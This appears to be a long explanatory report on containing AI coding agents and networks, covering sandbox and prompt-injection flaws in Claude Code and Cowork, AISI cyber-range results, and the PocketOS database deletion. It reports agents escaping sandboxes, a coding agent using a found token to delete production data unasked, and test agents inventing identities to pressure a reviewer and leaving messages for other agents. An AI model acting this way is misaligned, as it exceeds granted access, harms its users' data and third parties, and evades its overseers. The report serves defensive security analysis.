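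Anthropic had some warning of the problem. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that researchers first detected the flaw in Claude Code in October 2025. The security company PromptArmor found it again in Cowork in January and said that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, researchers demonstrated an attack of this kind within 48 hours of Cowork's launch. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic then began updating the virtual machine. The May account describes the flaw and the fix but not the earlier warning.

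### Software outside the boundary

A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project folder's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Those settings could include a command to run at startup, so opening a stranger's project could run the stranger's code. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads the settings, for the same reason that a server should authenticate a client before parsing its request.

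Claude Code's sandbox covers the commands Claude runs but, by design, not the built-in file tools, MCP servers (programs that provide extra tools) or hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments). To restrict all of these, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program.

If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, which goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude can ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. A company can turn off both behaviours.

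Anthropic says the established components, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, have been dependable, while the code it wrote around them has failed. Its proxy for Cowork is the main example. Attackers have had years to test the established components, so Anthropic advises other developers to be wary of writing their own replacements.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from the environment for an internal security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ziv Karliner, head of the security company Pillar Security, argues in SC Media that containment has to cover every system that receives an agent's output and acts on it. His researchers presented seven cases in which agents in popular coding tools got past their sandboxes by using trusted software outside them. For example, forbidding an agent to run a certain program achieves little if the agent can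 write a file that another program later runs.

### The cost in visibility

Companies often install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to look for signs of an attack. This software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the isolation that confines Claude also blocks the software. Security staff can see that a virtual machine is running, but not what Claude is doing in it.

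Anthropic lets administrators export logs of Cowork's activity, but acknowledges that reading logs afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. In June 2026, Cowork's activity was missing from the ordinary audit logs and from the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records. Since late August, Enterprise customers have been able to get full session transcripts through the Compliance API, according to Harmonic Security, although the ordinary audit log still omits Cowork. Moving Cowork to Anthropic's servers doesn't help EDR software monitor it, since the sessions no longer run on the customer's computers.

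Better logs would not solve the whole problem, because if an injection makes an agent send data through a permitted route, the log shows a successful authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, even though this causes delays and misses some attacks.

A company can keep more visibility by running the isolated environment itself. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* proposes giving each user a company-managed virtual machine with central logging and network access only to approved destinations.

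### NVIDIA's stricter advice

NVIDIA has a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Its main advice in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, that the operating system should enforce the limits, is close to Anthropic's. An application can check a command before it starts, but it can't control the other programs that the command launches.

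NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory: blocking network connections except to known destinations, blocking changes to files outside the project, and blocking changes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. The third is necessary because configuration files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit them could remove its own restrictions the next time it starts.

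NVIDIA also recommends several measures that go beyond the default settings of Claude Code's sandbox:

| | NVIDIA's advice | Claude Code's sandbox by default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside the project | Block it unless the agent needs the file | Allows most of the computer |
| Programs inside the sandbox | Everything the agent starts, including file tools and hooks | Commands and the programs they start |
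| Kernel | Separate from the computer's own | Shared with the computer |
| Exceptions | Ask every time, and never allow some actions even with approval | The user can approve a domain permanently |

The last row matters because an attacker can exploit an old approval. If a developer once let the agent contact a site for a good reason, a later injection can use that site without triggering a prompt. But NVIDIA also warns that people who are asked every time get used to approving. Its solution is to allow routine work inside the project without asking, so that prompts are rare.

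Cowork's virtual machine meets more of these recommendations, because it has its own kernel and keeps the user's credentials outside. NVIDIA also recommends giving an agent only the credentials it needs for its current task, preferably as short-lived tokens. Anthropic does something similar when Claude Code runs in the cloud. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the real key to the developer's GitHub account, checks that Claude is changing only the permitted branch, and then adds the key to the request.

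Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and loosen the sandbox's limits when a task needs network access or files elsewhere on the computer. This may be one reason its strictest settings are not the defaults.

### Outside tests

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of attacks by NVIDIA's team on a range of unnamed agents. The agents the team could exploit tended to share the same weaknesses: they accepted requests from too many people, could run any code, had unrestricted network access or stored passwords where the model could read them. Neither instructions to behave safely nor a second model checking the first reliably stopped the team.

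Network limits made the attacks slower and less reliable, because the testers had to work through the agent instead of connecting directly to its computer. They still sometimes persuaded an agent to reveal passwords in the chat. Egress controls don't stop an agent from answering the person it is talking to, so the leaks support keeping credentials out of the agent's environment altogether. NVIDIA offers its own sandbox, but the results come from attacks on working systems.

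Outside evidence about Claude's environments is more limited. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code against prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic notes that the attacks had been optimised against an older model. Trajectory Labs measured whether the model and its classifier resisted manipulation, and did not try to break out of a container or virtual machine.

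Harmonic Security's analysis of Cowork comes closer to an independent review, although the company sells help with securing Claude and the analysis mainly examines settings and documentation. It found that a company's network limits don't apply when Claude searches the web, fetches a web page or uses MCP tools. An administrator who turns off network access may therefore believe that Cowork is isolated when data can still leave by those routes. Harmonic also found that many of the policies companies use to manage employees' computers don't apply to Cowork's cloud sessions, which are on by default for Team customers.

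## The UK AI Security Institute's test networks and the value of dividing a network

Cowork's virtual machine limits what one agent can reach from one computer. A company can do the same across its whole network by restricting which computers may connect to each other. These limits matter most once an intruder, or a language model an intruder is using, has taken over a computer inside the network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how far models get from such a computer in a simulated company network.

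### How companies divide a network

Many companies guard the edge of their network and trust everything inside it. In a flat network, any computer can contact any other, so an attacker who takes over one laptop can then attack all the rest. Moving between computers this way is called lateral movement.

Network segmentation divides a network into segments and blocks any connection between segments unless a rule allows it. *An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks* (2026) lists three conventional ways to do this. A company can set up its network equipment so that computers sharing the same cables behave as if they were on separate networks. It can put firewalls, which inspect and block traffic, between the segments. It can also give each segment its own equipment, which isolates the segments best but is expensive and hard to change.

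Microsegmentation uses much smaller segments, sometimes a single computer or program. A shop's web server might be able to contact the order database but not the payroll system. The rules can run in the software that manages virtual machines, in the network equipment or in a program on each computer. According to *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics* (2026), early programs installed on each computer isolated workloads well but used a lot of the computers' resources. An intruder with administrator rights on a computer might also be able to turn the program off.

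The same paper describes a system that creates new segments when it detects abnormal behaviour, which makes it a reactive measure in Gutfraind's terms.

A zero trust system checks who is making each request and what they are allowed to access, even when the request comes from inside the network. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, write that zero trust is designed to minimise the harm attackers can do, on the assumption that they will get in. It works well with segmentation, because an attacker with a stolen password may pass the check on a permitted connection but can't use a connection that the network blocks.

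### The network as a graph

The network can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each computer and an arrow from one computer to another if the first may open a connection to the second. An attacker can move only along the arrows and has to take over each computer on the way.

Suppose a company has 20 computers on a flat network. Each can contact the other 19, so there are 20 × 19 = 380 permitted connections. If the company divides the network into four segments of five computers, named A, B, C and D, each segment has 5 × 4 = 20 connections inside it, or 80 in total. The company then allows three connections between segments, one from A to B, one from B to C and one from C to D.

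| Layout | Permitted connections | Other computers an intruder in segment A could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Flat network | 380 | 19 |
| Four segments with all three links | 83 | 19 |
| Four segments without the link from B to C | 82 | 9 |

Dividing the network removes 78% of the connections but doesn't put any computer out of reach, because the intruder can still move from segment to segment. Removing one more connection protects ten computers. The number of blocked connections is therefore a poor measure of security.

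Even with the three links, an attack is harder than on the flat network, where every computer is one step away. An intruder in A may have to take over seven computers in turn to reach a particular one in D, which takes longer and gives the company more chances to notice.

### How far the models got

AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", is about the size of this example. It has roughly 20 computers in four subnets, which are parts of a network with their own ranges of addresses. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The AI model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in from outside.

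AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and more models have done so since. The table combines these results with later ones from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

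| Model | Reported in 2026 | Runs completed | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| GLM-5.2 | July | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

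With only ten runs, the difference between three successes and six could be luck. The average number of steps is better evidence of progress, and the best average rose from 22 to 28.5 between April and July. Failed runs could also get more than halfway through the attack. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps overall, so its seven failures must have averaged about 18 steps.

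AISI has a second network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. The newer version completed the attack in three of ten runs.

The results probably understate what a well-funded attacker could do, because AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens and Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit. But AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary users can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download it.

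### What the test network lacked

The test network had no security staff, real or simulated, and no defensive software, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

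The network's designers also deliberately included an attack path, a chain of weaknesses leading from the start to full control. The completed runs therefore show that models can follow such a route across four subnets, but not what happens when the division of the network leaves no route. AISI's posts on these results report no test in which the segmentation changed, so they can't show how much the four subnets slowed the models down.

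In April, AISI said it would build networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. By late November, it had not listed any results from such a network on its blog.

### Experiments with different layouts

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison. It set language-model attackers against language-model defenders. The attackers all ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and were each told to imitate one of five known hacking groups. The defenders had 30 minutes to prepare, and each session lasted about six hours in total. On a flat company network, the attackers succeeded in all ten sessions and took over two to 12 computers each time. On a segmented military network, all ten sessions ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

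The networks also differed in their computers and login credentials, so this is weaker evidence for segmentation than it looks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) partly attributes the defence of the military network in an earlier test to security settings that were already in place. Many of the same researchers worked on both papers. Their company, Alias Robotics, makes the attacking and defending agents, and another company involved supplied the networks.

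Segmentation did not stop an attacking agent from taking over the whole military network when nobody defended it. The takeover took about 48 hours, compared with four hours for the company network. The sessions with defenders gave attackers only five and a half hours, which may have been too little time for an attack to succeed. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have made no difference, because the attackers had run out of routes and were repeating their scans.

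Adding a defender also helped more on the military network. In the earlier study, the number of computers lost there fell from 16 to none. On the company network, losses fell by 45% and the attack took three times as long. A plausible explanation is that segmentation slows an attacker enough for a defender to respond. Testing this would require running the same attacks on the same computers with different connections between them.

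*Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026) tested three attack programs, written by a language model, on six simulated network layouts. One program took the firewall rules into account and succeeded in 94.5% of runs. It always succeeded on five layouts, which implies a success rate of about 67% on the sixth if each layout had the same number of runs. Another program tried connections blindly and succeeded in 80% of runs, with some failures where firewalls blocked it. Segmentation therefore seems to help less against an attacker that plans around it. This is weak evidence, because each simulated attack took a fraction of a second and real networks are much less predictable.

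Other studies leave the same gap. *COHORT* (2026) used three layouts of increasing complexity, but its attacks were scripted and its defending agents could not change the layout. *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics* cites work by Basta and colleagues, who found microsegmented networks significantly less vulnerable than flat ones, but mentions no test with language models.

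### Why repetition defeats some barriers

The case for removing connections also rests on how barriers hold up against repeated attempts. Suppose three barriers protect a database, and each gives way with probability 0.3. One might be a detector that sometimes misses an attack, another an employee who sometimes approves a bad request, and another a password that may be easy to guess. The chance that a single attempt passes all three is:

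0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.027)ⁿ

| Attempts | Three barriers | Four barriers | No connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 10 | 24% | 8% | 0% |
| 100 | 94% | 56% | 0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0% |

With a fourth barrier of the same kind, an attacker needs about 3.3 times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This was a serious obstacle when each attempt took an expert several days, but it is a much smaller one when software makes the attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full-length run on its networks at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even with the most expensive of these, a hundred runs would cost about $8,500. DeepSeek's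 model, the cheapest, made less progress on "The Last Ones" than the other two.

Attackers do even better if they can keep their progress. An attacker who has to start again after every failure needs 1 / 0.027, or about 37, attempts on average, while one who can stay behind each barrier they pass needs about 3.3 tries per barrier, or ten in total. Finding and removing intruders between attempts therefore makes the same barriers considerably more effective.

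Real attempts are not independent. If a model fails at the same obstacle every time, more attempts don't help. In the extreme case, a model could break into 2.7% of networks whenever it tried and never break into the others, so 100 attempts on one network would be no better than one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) that separate parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, as it would in a network. Their main experiment covered software engineering, mathematics and medicine, so the result may not apply to attacks. Repeated attempts can also alert the defenders.

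A missing connection is different because its protection doesn't depend on chance. If a firewall has no rule allowing the laptop to contact the database, it refuses every request. In Microsoft's terms, this is a deterministic defence. Repeating an attempt is easy and can eventually get an attacker past a barrier that sometimes fails, but it doesn't help where there is no connection.

The zeros in the table are correct only if the block works and no other route exists. A firewall is software and may have a flaw, and models have become good at finding flaws, as the Firefox results show. But a blocked attacker has to find that flaw or another route, which is harder than trying the same thing again.

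### When the permitted connection is the problem

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in July in which seven models made 122 attempts at a security challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the attempts, agents used this access to act against real people or organisations without permission. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

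The agents ran in virtual machines, and AISI found no attempt to break out of them, so the incident doesn't show how well the virtual machines would have resisted one. The agents could cause trouble without escaping because the internet connection already gave them access to the outside world. AISI is now adding finer network controls to these tests and will require a reason for granting internet access.

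Repeated attempts can also be more effective than the formula suggests, because earlier attempts can help later ones. In this incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them.

### Exceptions and shared administrator accounts

A common objection to segmentation is that real networks rarely match the plan. Someone opens a connection for an urgent repair and forgets to close it, or a new program needs access to three segments. Administrators also need to manage every computer, and they often use one account for all of them.

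In the example with 20 computers, the company protected ten of them by removing the link from B to C. Suppose it now lets an administrator's computer in A contact every machine. This adds 15 connections, for a total of 97, still far fewer than the original 380. But an intruder in A who takes over that computer can again reach all 19 others. If the administrator's password works everywhere, the intruder may not have to break into each one separately. NotPetya, the malware that struck the shipping company Maersk in 2017, also used stolen credentials to spread.

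The experiments by Balassone and colleagues support this objection. In eight of the ten sessions on the company network, the attackers took over the defenders' management software and used it to control other computers, though nobody had told them to. The software could reach many machines, which made it as useful to the attackers as to the defenders. One of the defences that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested creates a similar risk, because it gives a single defending agent full control of every computer.

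Mistakes in the settings are also common enough that models can find them even in a well-run organisation. AISI had several recent models look for errors in a test copy of its own research platform, and every model found something worth fixing. This ability helps attackers, but a company can run the same search first.

Correcting access rules has its own risks. In one test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a smaller model defending the company network detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took control of 11 of the 13 computers, as many as with no defender. Human administrators can lock themselves out too, which is a reason to make changes gradually and keep a tested way back in.

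These studies cover short attacks on networks built for testing. They don't follow a company's segmentation project over several years, so they can't show how often exceptions undo the original design or how much work it takes to remove them.

A company can at least draw the graph from the rules and accounts in use, instead of from the plan. It can then work out which computers an intruder could reach from an ordinary laptop and remove the connections that matter most. In the example, the company could give each segment its own administrator's computer with a separate password. An intruder in A could then reach only nine other computers again, although the administrators would have to manage four sets of credentials instead of one.

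## PocketOS, where one command deleted a database and its backups

A credential that works everywhere can defeat the barriers between parts of a network, and a coding agent may come across one by accident. On 24 April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, found such a credential and used it to delete the company's live database. The same command also deleted the backups.

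### The deletion

The company's founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says PocketOS used the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The company rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud provider that calls each unit of storage a volume. It had a production environment, which customers used, and a staging environment, where developers tested changes.

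According to Crane, the deletion happened in four steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when some login details failed to match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
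4. It sent one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control Railway's services. The token was also valid for deleting storage, so Railway deleted the production volume.

The deletion took nine seconds. Some reports misdate it. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday and the day Crane published his post. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry has the correct date.

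### What the founder and the provider said

Crane wrote that Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data, and that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored that one. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

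Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. Both he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

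Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that there was still data to restore because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in addition to any backups the customer schedules. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper says exactly which copy the recovered data came from.

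The two sides also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab lists three kinds, which give access to a whole account, one workspace, or a single project or environment. Outside apps get separate permissions. PocketOS's token had the widest access, though he admits Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

A writer for The Daily WTF, a website about programming disasters, tried creating a token and found that the narrowest kind works in only one environment but can do anything there, including delete volumes. Crane was therefore wrong that customers couldn't limit a token to one environment, but right that they couldn't limit it to one kind of task. Even the narrowest token for managing PocketOS's production domains could have deleted its production database.

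### A delay that only the dashboard had

Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion. When a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before removing it and emailed the customer a link to undo the deletion. But deletions through the API took effect immediately.

Another customer had discovered this difference 11 days earlier. antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, describes a database that wouldn't start because it had two volumes attached in the same place. On 13 April, the customer deleted one of them through the API, then realised it held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* also warned that deletion with this command was permanent.

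The employee did not mention the disaster backups in the reply. It is unclear whether Railway could also have recovered this customer's data, or whether the customer would have had to reach someone more senior.

Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the PocketOS incident had prompted it to apply the 48-hour delay to API deletions. After the incident, it also began delaying the deletion of backups. By August, not even Railway's staff could shorten the delay, according to a reply from its support bot in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026). An unchangeable delay is useful because an agent that could cancel it would need only a second command to delete the data immediately.

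Cooper also promoted a Railway product called Guardrails, which lets administrators forbid certain actions. At the time, it covered only two actions, both of which expose a service to the internet, so it would not have prevented the deletion.

As a different safeguard, Railway's own agent lists destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect. In May, danniel-porto (2026) complained in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that this agent had erased a database. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed the changes as discarded, and that Railway had therefore never applied them.

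### Which barriers would have been enough

PocketOS lacked four barriers, any one of which would have greatly reduced the harm:

| Barrier | Effect on the command | Data lost for good | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment separation, with no production credentials where the staging agent could find them | The agent has no token that can delete the volume | None | None |
| A token that can only manage domains | Railway refuses the command | None | None |
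| Delayed deletion of the volume and its backups | Railway accepts the command but can reverse it | None, if someone notices within 48 hours | Until someone undoes the deletion |
| A daily backup outside the failure domain | Railway deletes the volume | Up to a day's data | Until someone restores the backup |

Either of the first two would have prevented this deletion. PocketOS could have provided the first on its own by storing the token where the agent couldn't read it, but not the second, because Railway offered no such token.

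Delayed deletion would have saved all the data, though the booking system would still have gone down. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so nearly all of the 48-hour window would have remained. The delay gives less protection to data that people rarely look at. If an agent deletes an old archive at five on a Friday afternoon, the window closes at five on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

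An independent backup helps in the widest range of cases because it works no matter how the original was lost, but it is the only one of the four that normally loses some data.

Crane also wanted a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or replying to an email. A writer at The Daily WTF was sceptical, having seen few cloud providers ask for this in their APIs, and thought it fair to assume that anyone using the proper credentials intends the command. A reader of the site pointed out a compromise in Amazon's cloud service, where a program must turn off deletion protection for some important resources with one command before deleting them with another. This would stop a careless command, but an agent trying to remove an obstacle might send both.

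### The 3-2-1 rule, recovery point and recovery time

A common backup rule, called 3-2-1, is to keep three copies of the data, counting the original, on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. This makes it less likely that one event destroys every copy.

PocketOS may have come close to following the rule. It had the live database, the backups on Railway and the three-month-old copy. The Daily WTF infers that PocketOS had made the old copy outside Railway's volume system and then stopped making new ones. One command removed both the database and the backups on Railway, so they were in the same failure domain. The other copy survived but was badly out of date. The rule specifies the number of copies, but not how recent they must be or who can delete them. Immutable copies address only the risk of deletion.

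Two other measures show how useful a backup would be. The recovery point is the moment to which an organisation can restore its data, so everything newer is lost. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the service working again. Organisations usually set a target for each and choose backups that meet both.

Railway's *Backups* documentation lists three schedules. The table shows the most a customer could lose under each, assuming a hypothetical rental firm that takes 40 bookings a day.

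| Backup | Longest gap since the last copy | Bookings lost | How long Railway keeps each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 24 hours | 40 | 6 days |
| Weekly | 7 days | 280 | 27 days |
| Monthly | 30 days | 1,200 | 89 days |
| PocketOS's old copy | About 90 days | 3,600 | Not applicable |

Frequent backups let a customer restore more recent data, but Railway deletes them sooner. If an agent corrupts some records and nobody notices for a week, every remaining daily backup contains the corruption. The customer would then need a weekly or monthly copy, which is why Railway lets customers combine the schedules.

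PocketOS was operating again from its old copy by the time Crane wrote his post, so its recovery time was roughly a day and its recovery point was three months back. Railway restored the data about two days after the deletion, which apparently moved the recovery point to about the moment the deletion happened. The restoration took only half an hour. Most of the delay came from finding out whether a usable copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it. A customer can avoid that delay by practising a restore beforehand.

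Railway's documentation includes the caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The 48-hour delay gives customers time to react, but these backups still depend on the volume they are meant to protect.

The same can happen on a single computer. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a coding agent followed links out of a test folder and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the local history from which the developer could have restored them. The account comes from a Reddit post that its writer later deleted, but it illustrates why a backup on the same disk is of little use if the agent can delete both the files and the backup.

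### Other agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, before the PocketOS incident, an agent from the coding company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). A code freeze is only an instruction unless the system also blocks changes. PocketOS had also given its agent written rules, but both agents could still delete the data.

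A case from July 2026 shows a limit of delayed deletion. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's Reddit post about a personal website. The developer had given Claude Opus 5 a direct connection to the live database and permission to run commands. To compare two versions of the database's structure, the agent used a tool that needs a temporary database to work in, but gave it the address of the live one. The tool emptied the database it was given, as designed, and rebuilt it from outdated files.

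The reset affected all 22 tables, including users and reviews. Two tables were lost because the outdated files didn't include them. Backups and other sources preserved most of the information, but the developer still had to rebuild the site.

The agent at PocketOS found a credential that its user had not meant it to have, whereas this developer had deliberately granted access. The command also looked harmless because its name refers to comparing, not deleting. A delay on deleting volumes would not have applied, because the volume's contents were deleted but the volume itself was not. A separate test database would have prevented the loss, as would a login that could only read the live data.

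### When the whole provider fails

On 19 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS incident, Google Cloud mistakenly suspended Railway's account in an automated action that affected many customers. In Railway's incident report, Khanduri and De Arkland write that the resulting outage lasted about eight hours and at its worst made every Railway customer's service unreachable.

Besides Google Cloud, Railway used its own hardware and Amazon's cloud, and the services there kept running. But Railway's network needed a list of where each service was, and the system that supplied the list ran on Google Cloud. The network used a saved copy until it expired. Then visitors could no longer reach the services outside Google Cloud either.

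Railway had spread its databases over several of Google's data centres, which protects against a fire or power cut in one of them. But the databases all depended on one account, so suspending it disabled them all. The account was their failure domain, in the sense used for PocketOS's backups.

Google restored access to the account nine minutes after suspending it. The disks were not back until 23:54, about an hour and a half after the suspension, and the network was not working again until after 01:30. Fixing the cause of a failure can therefore be a small part of the recovery time. Railway said it would spread its databases across Amazon's cloud and its own hardware, and keep Google only as a fallback.

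The report describes an interruption, not a permanent loss of customers' data. A provider's mistake can also destroy data. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund with $124 billion. Copying the data between regions did not protect it because the deletion applied to those copies too. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), the fund would have lost everything it stored there without a backup at another company.

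Railway's disaster backups protect a customer like PocketOS against a failed disk or a flooded data centre, but they do not help while Railway is offline or in dispute with the customer. Only a copy held outside Railway, under a different account, helps in those cases, though it also gives a thief another place to steal the data from.

### User, model or platform

Crane mainly blamed Railway and Cursor. Some readers blamed him for giving the agent too much access, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access". Crane's answer, quoted by Information Age, was "Didn't give it access, it found it". That may be true, but an agent that can read files and run commands can use any token it finds in them. The Daily WTF makes a stronger case against PocketOS, which left a credential in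 a file, relied on one company for both its data and its recent backups, and overlooked a documented warning.

The model also made a serious error, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. As evidence, Crane published the model's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The Daily WTF rightly objects that a model asked to explain itself produces plausible text from what is in its input. The confession shows that the rules were in that input, but not why the model acted as it did. The rule it quoted about destructive commands referred specifically to Git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it did not literally cover Railway's API.

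Railway had judged a 48-hour delay on deletions worthwhile for people using its dashboard, but left it out of the interface that agents and scripts use. It has since partly reversed its decisions, and the delay now protects all its customers, including those who store tokens carelessly. Railway's failure therefore seems the most important one to fix, even though PocketOS could have prevented its own loss. A more careful model would not have removed the risk, because the customer who lost a database on 13 April described deleting it personally, with the same command.

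## Maersk, whose synchronised copies were destroyed together, and ransomware today

PocketOS lost its recent backups because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. The Danish shipping company Maersk had about 150 synchronised copies of the data that controlled access to its network. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware destroyed all but one, which survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

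### The attack and the recovery

CIO Dive classes NotPetya as a wiper, malware that destroys data, although it looked like ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. According to a case study from Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA, 2022), NotPetya combined two existing tools. EternalBlue, stolen from the US National Security Agency, exploited a flaw in Windows. Mimikatz, written by a French researcher, extracts passwords from a computer's memory. A computer with the latest security updates could therefore still be infected if a password taken from another machine worked on it.

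Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation*, an account by a firm that helped Maersk recover, puts the damage at more than 60,000 infected PCs in over 120 countries. Maersk also shut down some systems as a precaution, and staff took orders by hand. The day after the attack, a Maersk executive said the company had lost no data (Fortune, 2017), which turned out to be too optimistic.

TimeMachineGo (2018) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg's account that Maersk's staff found backups of almost all the individual servers, between three and seven days old, but no backup of the domain controllers. Domain controllers hold a map of the network and decide who may use which system. Maersk's synchronised with one another so that any of them could replace the rest. Nobody had planned for losing them all at once, and one employee remembered thinking that without them "we can't recover anything".

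After calling hundreds of administrators around the world, the staff found one intact controller in Ghana, according to the same account, which Bekker (2018) also quotes. The office's internet connection was so slow that sending the data to Britain would have taken days. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) reports that an employee instead carried a hard drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to London. Maersk's head of security later said the surviving machine was in Lagos, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Both versions attribute the machine's survival to a power cut, and the handover in Nigeria may explain why they disagree about its location.

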